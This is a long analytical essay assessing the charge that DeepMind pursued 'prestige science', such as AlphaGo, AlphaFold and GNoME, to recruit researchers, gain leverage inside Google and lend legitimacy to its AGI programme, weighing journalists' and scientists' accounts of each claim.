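# DeepMind's prestige science: recruiting, leverage inside Google, and legitimacy for its AGI programme

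## DeepMind, its stated aim, and the charge against its science

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It has been called Google DeepMind since a merger in 2023, and it builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Most people outside the field know it for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

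The founders had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans can. Definitions vary slightly. Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, required performance at least as good as a human's, while Cyprus Mail (2026) required intelligence comparable to a human's across a broad range of tasks. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are not general in this sense, because neither can do the other's task or write a letter.

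Critics, including journalists and former staff, argue that DeepMind spent years on these projects as prestige science, meaning research whose results win standing among scientists and the public, whatever else they achieve. They say the prestige served the AGI programme by attracting elite researchers, winning DeepMind money and freedom inside Google, and making the pursuit of AGI look benign. The term "prestige science" does not imply that the science was poor, and hardly anyone says it was.

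### From a conference talk to a Nobel Prize

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he did a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Suleyman was a childhood friend. Parmy Olson, whose book *Supremacy* (2024) is about DeepMind and its rival OpenAI, told the podcast Keen On America that AGI was then a fringe idea that could get a scientist ridiculed. The three talked about it in an Italian restaurant near the university because they felt they could not do so on university premises.

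Hassabis stated the aim publicly in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a Californian conference on the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. DeepMind eventually raised £2m, £1.4m of it from Thiel. Hassabis formally founded the company that November. Its mission, which Hodson found unchanged nine years later, was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

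Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600m according to Hodson and $650m according to Olson. Accounts of why Hassabis sold differ in detail, but all connect the sale to his pursuit of AGI. Olson said that large technology companies were offering his engineers two or three times their pay, and that he concluded he could not reach AGI without a rich backer. A book review on the forum LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives most weight to Google's credible promise of enough computing power. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Facebook.

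In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Hodson put the audience at 280 million. Fortune (2020) recounted that Hassabis, followed by a film crew on a walk after the victory, told his colleague David Silver that they could solve protein folding. The first AlphaFold outdid its competitors in December 2018, and the second, in 2020, led to the Nobel.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed Google, which merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, in April 2023. In its announcement, Google put Hassabis in charge of its "most capable and responsible general AI systems" and tied that research to the next generation of its products. In October 2024, Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who works on protein design (Google DeepMind, *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry*, 2024).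 In his Nobel lecture that December, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis showed a slide that read "founded in 2010 as a research lab to build AGI".

Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in a single week in June 2026 Google lost Jumper to the AI company Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's holding company. "I've been working towards AGI my whole life," he wrote in a note quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

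Over sixteen years, Hassabis has stated the same aim at a futurist conference, in a Nobel lecture and in a farewell note of sorts. DeepMind's science did not obscure that aim, so the charge must be about how the science helped the company pursue it.

### Three claims

The recruiting claim is that landmark results (publicly announced achievements on famous problems, usually with a paper in a leading journal) and freedom to publish drew researchers whom DeepMind needed for AGI. Hodson makes about half of this claim. He wrote that Hassabis's research programme, with its freedom from the pressures of academia, had attracted hundreds of the world's most talented experts, but he credited the work, the mission and loyalty to Hassabis rather than any particular triumph. Olson's account casts doubt on the role of landmark results. When Facebook, Google and Microsoft went looking for the top scientists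 in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, they found that DeepMind had already hired them. That was before the sale, and two years before AlphaGo's match.

The recruiting claim holds only if people joined because of DeepMind's results or its publishing, when many of them could have earned more elsewhere, and then did work that the AGI programme needed. A structural biologist who came for AlphaFold and kept working on proteins would not support it.

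Hodson is the main source of the claim that landmark results won DeepMind budget and autonomy from Google. He listed favourable publicity among the means by which Hassabis could hold his own against DeepMind's owner, and noted that it "requires constant replenishment". He read the careful unveiling of each advance as "managing up", a way to signal DeepMind's reputational worth to the people above it. After the Nobel, Olson made a narrower forecast in her column *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024), which The Star carried from Bloomberg Opinion. She wrote that the prize would surely give Hassabis more credibility at Alphabet.

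The claim that prestige gave DeepMind leverage holds only if a handful of executives granted it money or independence that they would have refused an equally able laboratory without the headlines. Other explanations are plausible. Olson herself attributed much of DeepMind's early independence to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who trusted Hassabis and already believed in AGI. Hodson pointed to Google's interest in keeping DeepMind's staff away from Facebook and Apple. The claim also has to account for Google's eventual refusal to let DeepMind spin out, after long negotiations that DeepMind code-named Project Mario.

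The legitimacy claim is that landmark results made the public, scientists and governments more accepting of DeepMind's AGI programme and of Google. Olson makes it most clearly in her column. Antitrust regulators were pressing Google at the time, and she expected two Nobels linked to its scientists to help the company present its services as good for society. She also saw a risk that the recognition would obscure concerns about the technology and about the concentration of AI power in a few companies. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) argued that the prize helps to legitimise the privatisation of science. She supported this by saying that no employee of a multinational had won a natural-science Nobel before, which is wrong, because Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer won the physics prize in 1986 while working for IBM.

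Both writers published within weeks of the award, too early to measure the effect they predicted. Both also wrote more about Google, or corporate science, than about AGI. Hodson came closer to AGI when he reported that DeepMind felt it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of it. But he was explaining why managers vetted researchers' papers, and that concern was a motive for keeping quiet. Establishing the legitimacy claim would require finding people whose opinions changed, linking the change to the landmarks, and showing that approval of protein science carried over to the AGI programme, a quite different project. The last step is the hardest, because a regulator can admire AlphaFold and still sue Google over its search engine.

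The full charge combines claims from different writers, none of whom makes all three. A reader who rejects one claim has no reason yet to reject the others.

### The weak version and the strong one

Each claim is about effects, which are weak evidence of purpose, so the charge has two versions. The weak version is that DeepMind's science also served the AGI programme, whatever else it was for. The strong version is that Hassabis and his colleagues chose the science mainly because it would serve that programme.

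Hassabis has conceded something that sounds like the weak version. In the interview that O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS* reproduces, he called games "just our training domain" for general algorithms that DeepMind could apply to real problems, and his Nobel slides present game-playing AI as a "critical stepping stone". He was conceding a point about technique, since building a Go program teaches researchers about learning and those lessons may carry over. The critics mean reputation, which could have helped DeepMind even if AlphaGo had taught it nothing of general use.

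The strong version needs evidence of what DeepMind intended when it chose its problems. That could be internal records, first-hand testimony, cases in which the company chose a more visible problem over a more valuable one, or its conduct once it no longer needed the prestige. The most suggestive evidence so far is Olson's report that Hassabis set his staff a target for Nobel Prizes over the coming decade, two or three according to her podcast account and between three and five according to her column. Someone who sets such a target is plainly choosing problems with prizes in mind, but he may simply want the prizes. Olson reads him that way, as someone "driven by prestige", and she does not describe the target as a means of reaching AGI. Nor does she see "malintent" in him. In her account, the economics of building AGI pushed both Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman to turn to large technology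 companies, and their humanitarian goals faded.

Mallaby reverses the strong version of the charge. *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where he is a senior fellow, quotes him as writing that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". If so, AGI is a means to science. The mission statement also puts intelligence first and everything else after, and on this reading AlphaFold looks like an early result from the second part. The size of the project fits either reading. Olson put the AlphaFold team of 2020 at two dozen people, and DeepMind's workforce at roughly 1,500. A leader might keep the team that small to gain prestige at little expense, or because they loved the problem but had a larger one to fund.

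### The witnesses

Hodson spoke to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors. Most were anonymous because they weren't authorised to talk about the company, and the researchers among them cited strict non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis refused repeated requests for an interview. The article is especially valuable because Hodson's sources were talking in 2019, before the second AlphaFold, the merger or the Nobel could affect their memories. But he attributes the passages on publicity and "managing up" to nobody. The one quotation he sets beside them comes from a Google employee who thought DeepMind wanted "some PR" to show its value within Alphabet, and that person was talking about software for cooling data centres, not a major scientific result. His leverage claim is best taken as a well-informed reporter's inference.

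Cade Metz of the New York Times was in Seoul for the AlphaGo match, which inspired his book *Genius Makers* (2021). Barnes & Noble's blurb credits him with "hundreds of interviews". The book centres on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and also covers DeepMind, Google, Facebook and others. In *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, Hackford (2021) summarised a public conversation about the book, and in her summary Metz makes none of the three claims. He comes closest with a general remark that companies promote themselves and resist the idea that they cause problems. Metz is a witness to the match and to the market for researchers, in which Google paid $44m for Hinton and two colleagues.

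Olson has reported on DeepMind for years. At the Wall Street Journal she broke the story of its attempt to separate from Google, and for *Supremacy* she talked to Legg and to former executives. She is open about her stance and described the last quarter of the book as almost a polemic. Her accounts of who told her what deserve more trust than her figures. She has given two versions of the Nobel target and has dated the sale to 2015, a year late.

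Mallaby spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis, more than anyone else outside the company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, he also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, on Hinton, and on Ilya Sutskever, for years OpenAI's leading scientist. His biography is therefore the best record of how Hassabis explains himself. The strong version of the charge depends on motive, and there the biography is also the account most likely to reflect Hassabis's own view. Digitopoly's *Book review* praises the rich inside story but finds little on how DeepMind's discoveries reached Google's services. This gap matters for the leverage claim, because judging what fame was worth to DeepMind requires knowing what its technology was worth to Google without the fame. Mallaby also finished the book before Hassabis stepped down.

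Few DeepMind staff have said anything under their own names that bears on the charge. Ben Faulkner, a former operations manager, told Hodson that Hassabis was "a bit of a magnet" for talent. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned publicly in June 2026, but his reason was a Pentagon contract. Unnamed staff said more in 2026, though their accounts are harder to weigh. Nolan relied on three current employees and one former one, who spoke in the days after the reshuffle, when morale was low, and a Google spokesperson disputed several of their points. One engineer told her they had never seen Hassabis walk around the area where the Gemini teams sit. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on two sources who knew Hassabis's thinking and were kinder to him. They said he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive rather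 than a scientist. The two accounts are compatible, and both describe Hassabis in 2026, a decade after he chose to work on Go and proteins.

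## How DeepMind chose and announced its landmark results

Success is easy to measure in both Go and protein structure prediction. A Go program either beats the champion or loses, and a predicted protein structure either matches the one measured in a laboratory or does not. John Moult, a computational biologist, co-founded CASP, the recurring blind test in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Interviewed in August 2026 for Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could show success or failure "in a clean way".

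That phrase fits the critics' view, but Moult added that the aim was to "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". A laboratory that wants to build AGI needs to know whether its methods work, and an objective score makes it difficult for researchers to fool themselves.

### Choosing the problem

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said that a problem suitable for AI should have an enormous number of possible combinations to search, a clear metric to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Go has about 10^170 possible positions and an unambiguous winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. A typical protein could take an estimated 10^300 shapes, and biologists had already measured some 170,000 structures.

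These criteria are technical, since a neural network learns by reducing its error and somebody has to define the error. But any problem that meets them also yields a result that fits in a headline, so DeepMind's preference for scored problems is poor evidence of motive. Its preference for famous problems is better evidence, because many obscure scheduling problems would also pass Hassabis's test.

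According to Pushmeet Kohli, who ran DeepMind's science division, the company looked for "root node" problems, meaning fundamental ones whose solution opens up many others (Kahn 2020, *Know when to fold ’em*). This explanation fits DeepMind's work on proteins well but is a poor fit for its work on Go. Kahn wrote that AlphaGo had little concrete impact outside Go and computer science.

The other explanation is Hassabis's Nobel target, which he had repeated to staff for years, according to Olson's column in The Star. When the first prize came, he said he had been hoping to win it that time. There is no Nobel for computing, so such a target should push a laboratory towards physics, chemistry and medicine, although the physics committee honoured machine learning in the same week as his prize. This explanation also fits DeepMind's work on proteins better than its work on Go. But the target may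 not have prompted the protein work either, because Kahn traces Hassabis's interest to 2009, the year before he founded DeepMind, when he heard about Foldit, an online game in which volunteers fold proteins.

### Strike teams

Once DeepMind had a target, it gave the work to a temporary group called a strike team. Hassabis told the Financial Times that DeepMind had hired 250 scientists to let their creativity "run riot" in standing research groups, and that it also set up strike teams for particular tasks, including AlphaGo (relayed in Murrell, 2017, *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process*). Researchers reported progress every two months, and team leaders allocated resources accordingly.

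According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, managers choose a moment to suspend open-ended research and put everyone on one shared codebase with a defined outcome. Mallaby has said that Hassabis brought this method from the video-game industry. DeepMind used it on AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and Hassabis then used it to combine DeepMind and Google Brain behind Gemini. If Mallaby is right, the landmarks helped the AGI programme in a way unrelated to reputation, by giving DeepMind's managers practice at delivering a large piece of engineering.

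Kahn reported that DeepMind started the AlphaFold team in 2016, shortly after the match in Seoul, with half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. "It's part of our philosophy that we start with generalists," Hassabis told him. John Jumper, who had a doctorate in computational biophysics, heard a rumour that DeepMind was interested in proteins and applied.

The team had computing power that few university groups could match. Training the second AlphaFold took 128 specialised AI computing units, according to Fortune (2020).

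### The Atari player

DeepMind's first landmark was a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the early 1980s. The preprint *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described it. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network used the last four frames to estimate how many points each available action would eventually bring, and the program usually took the action with the highest estimate.

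The program learned by correcting its estimates of the future reward each action would bring. Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a on screen s. After each move, the program compared this estimate with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it had just received, s′ is the new screen, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. It then adjusted the network to narrow the gap. To keep the learning stable, it stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. With the same design and settings for every game, the program beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

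Kahn credits the Atari work with getting DeepMind noticed by Google, which bought the company a month after the preprint. But Hodson wrote that Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale, so the preprint came too late to start those talks. If the Atari work attracted Google, Google must have learned of it before the preprint came out.

The fame came with a paper in *Nature* in February 2015, "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", which extended the test to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), the company's announcement, reported that the program outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional games tester, it scored above 75 in more than half the games. The *Nature* paper's title was therefore generous, since the program may have scored 75 or lower in almost half.

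Kumaran and Hassabis called the program the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They also imagined a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. The learning method was general in that it needed no adjustment from one game to the next, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. A few games remained too hard for the approach for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

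Breakout became the showpiece. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the program learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. Kumaran and Hassabis called this one of its "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Hodson objected that when Hassabis cited this example, he left out that the program would fail if someone moved the paddle even slightly higher.

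He named no experiment. The most likely source is *Schema Networks* (2017), by Kansky, Tom Silver (not DeepMind's David Silver) and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company. They trained A3C, a later DeepMind method, on ordinary Breakout, then raised the paddle by a few pixels and tested A3C without further training. It averaged 0.6 points a game, or 11.1 when the researchers also told it which pixels belonged to which object. Their own system averaged 41.4.

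The experiment is weaker evidence than Hodson's unqualified statement suggests. Vicarious was promoting a rival approach and did not test the program that Hassabis liked to cite. Kansky and colleagues reported no score for A3C on the unmodified game, so the size of the drop in its score is unknown. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, compared with 10 million for the 2013 Atari program.

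Later work supports Hodson's claim. *ToyBox* (2018) tested the tunnel strategy directly by giving trained agents a board with a tunnel one brick short of complete. The agents did not aim for the tunnel and kept hitting the ball to their usual spots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compared people and agents on simplified versions of 15 Atari games. People adapted easily, while the agents' scores dropped severely on most of the changes. Neither study used DeepMind's original player, but together they make Hodson's claim very likely true of it. DeepMind's scores were sound, but they could not support the interpretation that the player was "far-sighted".

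### AlphaGo in Seoul

DeepMind used matches against opponents to show how well its Go program, AlphaGo, could play. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it combined them with a search through possible continuations. It learned from human expert games and then from playing itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.

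Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, but DeepMind revealed the result only when *Nature* published the paper in late January. On 22 February it announced the details of the match against Lee Sedol, for a $1m prize. In its press release, two weeks before the first game, DeepMind called the tournament a "landmark" and promised a livestream, television coverage across Asia, commentary in English and Korean, and a press conference after every game (Google DeepMind, 2016).

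The people arranging the match knew its publicity value. One copy of the release still has the staff's planning notes attached, including a list of questions they expected from journalists. One question was whether Google was ready for worries about AI's rapid growth, given that many people believed the match would strengthen Google's position in AI even if AlphaGo lost.

The match was still a real test. Several professionals quoted in the release expected Lee to win, and DeepMind put its own chances at 50:50 in another of the prepared questions. DeepMind had chosen to hold the match after a private victory over a weaker player, but it could not control the result, and AlphaGo lost the fourth game.

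Hassabis wrote a fairly restrained account of the match afterwards on Google's blog. He presented it as a step towards general-purpose AI and hoped to apply some of AlphaGo's techniques to other challenges. He also wrote that "we're still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

The audience figures deserve more suspicion. An audience in the tens of millions is well supported, but the 280 million that Hodson gave is a promotional number. It also appears in ROCO Films' publicity for *AlphaGo*, the documentary about the match, as "over 280 million viewers". Google Arts & Culture gives "over 200 million". None of them explains how anyone counted the viewers. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* recorded a peak of 99,896 people on DeepMind's YouTube channel during the first game, though most of the audience was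 presumably watching in Asia on other services. Hassabis wrote of tens of millions watching live streams in China and of 200 million page views for a hashtag on the social network Sina Weibo, but one person can account for many page views.

There is better evidence that news of the result spread far beyond computer science. The British Go Association's list of British coverage includes *Nature*, the Daily Mail and the BBC's News at Ten. RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that the AlphaGo paper came ninth among the 100 most-discussed journal articles of 2016. Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, classes 80% of the X accounts that shared Silver and colleagues' paper as members of the public and 17% as scientists.

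The AlphaGo documentary prolonged the attention. Its director, Greg Kohs, had been in Seoul with a crew. The film premiered at New York's Tribeca festival in April 2017 (American Go Association, *New AlphaGo doc premieres at NYC Tribeca filmfest*, 2017). A documentary crew has to start work before anyone knows the ending, so DeepMind must have planned for a film as well as a paper.

### AlphaFold at CASP

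Moult's contest has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure to hold it back, and they give contestants only the sequence of the protein's building blocks, called amino acids. Each team submits a predicted structure. The organisers compare the predictions with the measured structures and rank the teams by average performance. Contestants therefore cannot tune their programs to the answers or grade their own predictions.

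DeepMind's first idea was to approach proteins as it had approached Go. Kahn reported that this proved problematic, partly because AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and predicting a protein's structure involves no opponent. The team turned to supervised learning, in which a network is trained on known examples, and used the public archive of measured protein structures. DeepMind kept the team structure and the eagerness for a public contest from its Go project, but less of the program itself carried over than Hassabis implied when he described games as a training ground.

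The 2018 system built on academic work. Biologists knew that two amino acids that tend to mutate together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. Jinbo Xu of the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago had pioneered using deep learning to predict these contacts. DeepMind trained one network to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids, which carries more information than whether they touch, and another to predict angles. A conventional program then refined the rough shape. The system beat every other team, although Fortune (2021) noted that it was still far less accurate than X-ray crystallography, the standard laboratory method.

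For 2020 the team rebuilt the system so that a single network predicted a protein's structure from its sequence and repeatedly refined the prediction. CASP's main measure runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that the prediction puts close to the right place. DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4. Hassabis had set the threshold for usefulness to experimental biologists at an average error of less than one ångström, about the width of an atom, and according to his Nobel slides, AlphaFold 2 met it.

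Fortune published Kahn's long inside account on 30 November 2020, the day DeepMind announced the result. It included interviews with Hassabis, Jumper and Kohli and photographs supplied by the company, so DeepMind had evidently given Kahn access beforehand. The *Nature* paper and the code followed in July 2021, and DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted structures. The full method was published more than seven months after the headlines, but the organisers of CASP had already vouched for the accuracy of the predictions.

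The claim that AlphaFold had "solved" the problem became slightly exaggerated as it was repeated, though people outside DeepMind had checked the underlying result. Scientific American quotes Moult as calling the problem "largely solved" in 2020. The qualifier is missing from Hassabis's Nobel slide, on which the organisers "declare the problem solved!" Moult still says that a number of related problems remain open. Many proteins change shape as they work or act as parts of larger machinery, and researchers struggle to predict those changes.

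By then, DeepMind regularly published in top journals. One of Hassabis's Nobel slides lists six other scientific projects from 2018 to 2023, on topics ranging from eye disease to weather forecasting. Three appeared in *Nature*, two in *Science* and one in *Nature Medicine*. Hassabis chose the list, so it shows what DeepMind wanted people to notice, not how much of its work reached such journals.

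### The materials that may not be new

One project on that slide, GNoME, was a system for predicting new crystals, and it had no opponent and no blind test. In November 2023 DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that it had found 2.2 million structures that, by their calculations, hold less energy than any mixture of previously known compounds with the same ingredients and so should not break down into them. After also comparing the new structures with one another, they judged nearly 400,000 stable and called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

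Press coverage made the claim larger. The Financial Times, in an extract on Human Progress, wrote that the trove was more than 45 times the number of such substances discovered in the history of science. That comparison counts all 2.2 million structures, and the multiple would be about eight if it counted only the stable ones. At a press briefing reported in Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), the team's leader, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, stressed that GNoME could find crystals with five and six elements after training on crystals with at most four.

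Five months later, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the lists in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the 384,870 entries in the stable database.

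Their more serious objection concerned atoms that are nearly interchangeable, such as neighbouring rare-earth metals. In a real crystal, at the temperatures chemists work at, such atoms usually mix at random over the same positions. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give each kind of atom its own fixed place, so a known crystal with its atoms artificially sorted looks like a new one. Sorting also lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could use symmetry to check the whole database. The two most common symmetry types among measured crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but little more than 2% of GNoME's.

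Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, and even if a quarter of the database had new structures, ten draws would miss them all about one time in eighteen. The symmetry figures are stronger evidence because they cover every entry. The dispute is also partly about the word "material", which Cheetham and Seshadri reserve for a compound with some demonstrated use. No list of predictions could contain a material by that standard. They thought the underlying approach was sound and expected the database to include some striking compounds.

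DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper gives the number as 736. This is good evidence that the predictions are credible, but it does little to show that they are useful, because the chemists who made those compounds had found them without GNoME's help. DeepMind had produced a large and partly reliable list of candidates, but announced it as an expansion of human knowledge.

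### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind had developed it with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and this time withheld the code. Outsiders got a written outline of the algorithm and a website for non-commercial use. The website limited the number of predictions a day and the choice of molecules, so outsiders could not run the program on the drug-like compounds for which the paper's claims mattered most.

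Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that the journal had waived its own standards, because other researchers could not properly test the claims or build on them. The editors replied that journals should engage with private companies because much of their research would otherwise never be peer reviewed. Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so that November, publishing the code for making predictions and letting academics apply for the trained network.

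The protesters objected to having to take DeepMind's word that AlphaFold 3 worked, although they never claimed that it didn't. They had not needed to trust DeepMind about AlphaFold 2, because CASP had tested it blind and anyone could download the code. The most likely reason for the change is commercial, since Isomorphic Labs was designing drugs and its competitors would have wanted the program, but DeepMind still wanted the *Nature* paper. Independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions of AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American.

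## Whether fame and freedom to publish drew the researchers

A company that publishes its research lets competitors read it, but it may find hiring easier, because many scientists want to publish and some will accept lower pay for a job that lets them. The claim that prestige science helped DeepMind recruit depends on whether the freedom to publish drew staff and whether its landmark results added to the attraction.

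### What a scientist will give up to publish

Economists treat permission to publish as part of a job's compensation. Suppose an open laboratory offers a researcher a yearly salary O and lets her publish, while a closed one offers C and does not let her publish. If she would give up at most v a year to keep publishing, she takes the open job when O + v ≥ C.

Suppose an open laboratory, which lets researchers publish, pays £200,000, and a closed one pays £250,000. A researcher who values publishing at £70,000 joins the open laboratory, because its offer is worth £270,000 to them, while a colleague who values it at £20,000 joins the closed one. The open laboratory pays the first researcher £50,000 less than the closed one would, and its offers appeal most to people who care about publishing.

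Measuring v is difficult because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, so comparing different people can make it look as if scientists give up no salary to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the salaries that different employers offered the same junior biologist. Employers who allowed publishing offered roughly 20 to 25% less, a discount that appeared only in these within-person comparisons. Stern also described an effect that pushes wages up at open firms, whose scientists may hear of commercially useful discoveries sooner and may receive a share of the profit.

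Scientists vary widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Some wanted a great deal of extra money to give up publishing, while others cared little and a few seemed to regard writing papers as a burden. The more able scientists tended to want more. If that holds in machine learning, a closed laboratory can hire people who don't mind secrecy cheaply, but it will struggle to hire the best. Both studies make it credible that some AI researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, but they cover biologists early in their careers, so Stern's discount can't simply be applied to AI researchers in London.

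Landmark results also attract researchers who want to work with the people who produced them. Any laboratory can promise to let its staff publish, but in 2016 only DeepMind could offer the chance to work with the AlphaGo team, an advantage it would lose if the team left.

### Why people joined

*Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), an article for the technology news site Sifted, reports that DeepMind spent much of the 2010s hiring machine-learning researchers from Europe's leading universities. "What DeepMind did was it bought academia," a former employee who had worked with the ethics team told Smith. In this account, the company hired professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities, on the understanding that they would only do research and would not have to make money.

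This is good support for the recruiting claim, but in a different form from Stern's. A lecturer who moved to DeepMind left a job with modest pay and complete freedom to publish. DeepMind had to offer nearly as much freedom, and could then easily beat the university's salary. Many of these recruits would have refused to come if they couldn't publish, but they didn't give up money for that freedom.

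Sid Jayakumar, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding the AI company Finster, gave Smith a similar account under his own name. He said the company hired senior engineers and researchers and asked them to "replicate an academic setting within industry". He thought this approach was unique at the time and necessary for building things like AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

A former DeepMind engineer went further in an interview for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), saying that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and that Google then suddenly asked them to build products. One engineer cannot know what everyone thought, but the remark fits Jayakumar's account. It also suggests how the recruiting claim's last condition, that the recruits did work the AGI programme needed, came to hold. After the merger, Google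 put many people who had come for open-ended research to work on Gemini.

All three witnesses had left by the time they spoke. They were comparing the old DeepMind with a new one that many researchers liked less, and they may have remembered the old one too fondly. A remark from 2017 doesn't have that problem. In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted on the blog Subrealism, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording discussed DeepMind's recent hiring of Mohammad Azar, one of his postdoctoral researchers. Kording said it was "perfectly understood that the bulk of the projects advance science". His opinion matters because academics advise their students on where to work, and he evidently saw DeepMind as a respectable place for a scientist to go. Hassabis had encouraged that view in a blog post that January, describing a "hybrid culture" between an academic department and a start-up.

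There may also be criticism that outsiders haven't heard. Radar Digital reported in November 2026 that DeepMind staff were protesting against contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says that it doesn't hold anyone who has left to these clauses, and that recent recruits have signed different terms. The dispute over the older contracts continues.

None of these people says that AlphaGo or AlphaFold brought them to DeepMind. They talk about freedom, so the claim that freedom attracted researchers has much stronger support than the claim that landmark results did. The timing further weakens the claim about landmark results, because DeepMind's early success in hiring deep-learning researchers came before AlphaGo, and John Jumper applied before AlphaFold existed.

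AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was so widely watched that it probably had some effect on applications. Smith wrote in 2023 that many AI engineers considered DeepMind "a killer place to have on the CV", and its famous results must account for some of that. DeepMind could compare applications before and after the match, but it seems not to have published the figures, so the claim that landmark results drew researchers is plausible but mostly untested.

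### What DeepMind paid

The obvious rival explanation is money. DeepMind spent £200m on staff in 2017, according to Hodson. Spread across the roughly 1,500 employees Olson later counted, that would average more than £130,000 each, including people who did no research. The workforce was smaller in 2017, so the true average was higher.

Few people left, which Hodson put down to the company offering both "an exhilarating mission and handsome pay". The founders and early employees had another reason to stay, because they could not leave with all the compensation promised in the sale until several years after it. A source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years.

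Fame and freedom to publish could have drawn researchers to DeepMind even though it paid well, if they could have earned more elsewhere. The clearest evidence that they could is that, by Olson's account, rivals were offering Hassabis's engineers far higher pay before the sale to Google. Those who stayed were giving up a lot of money each year. But some of them probably held shares in DeepMind, which Google was about to buy, so they may have given up less than it appears.

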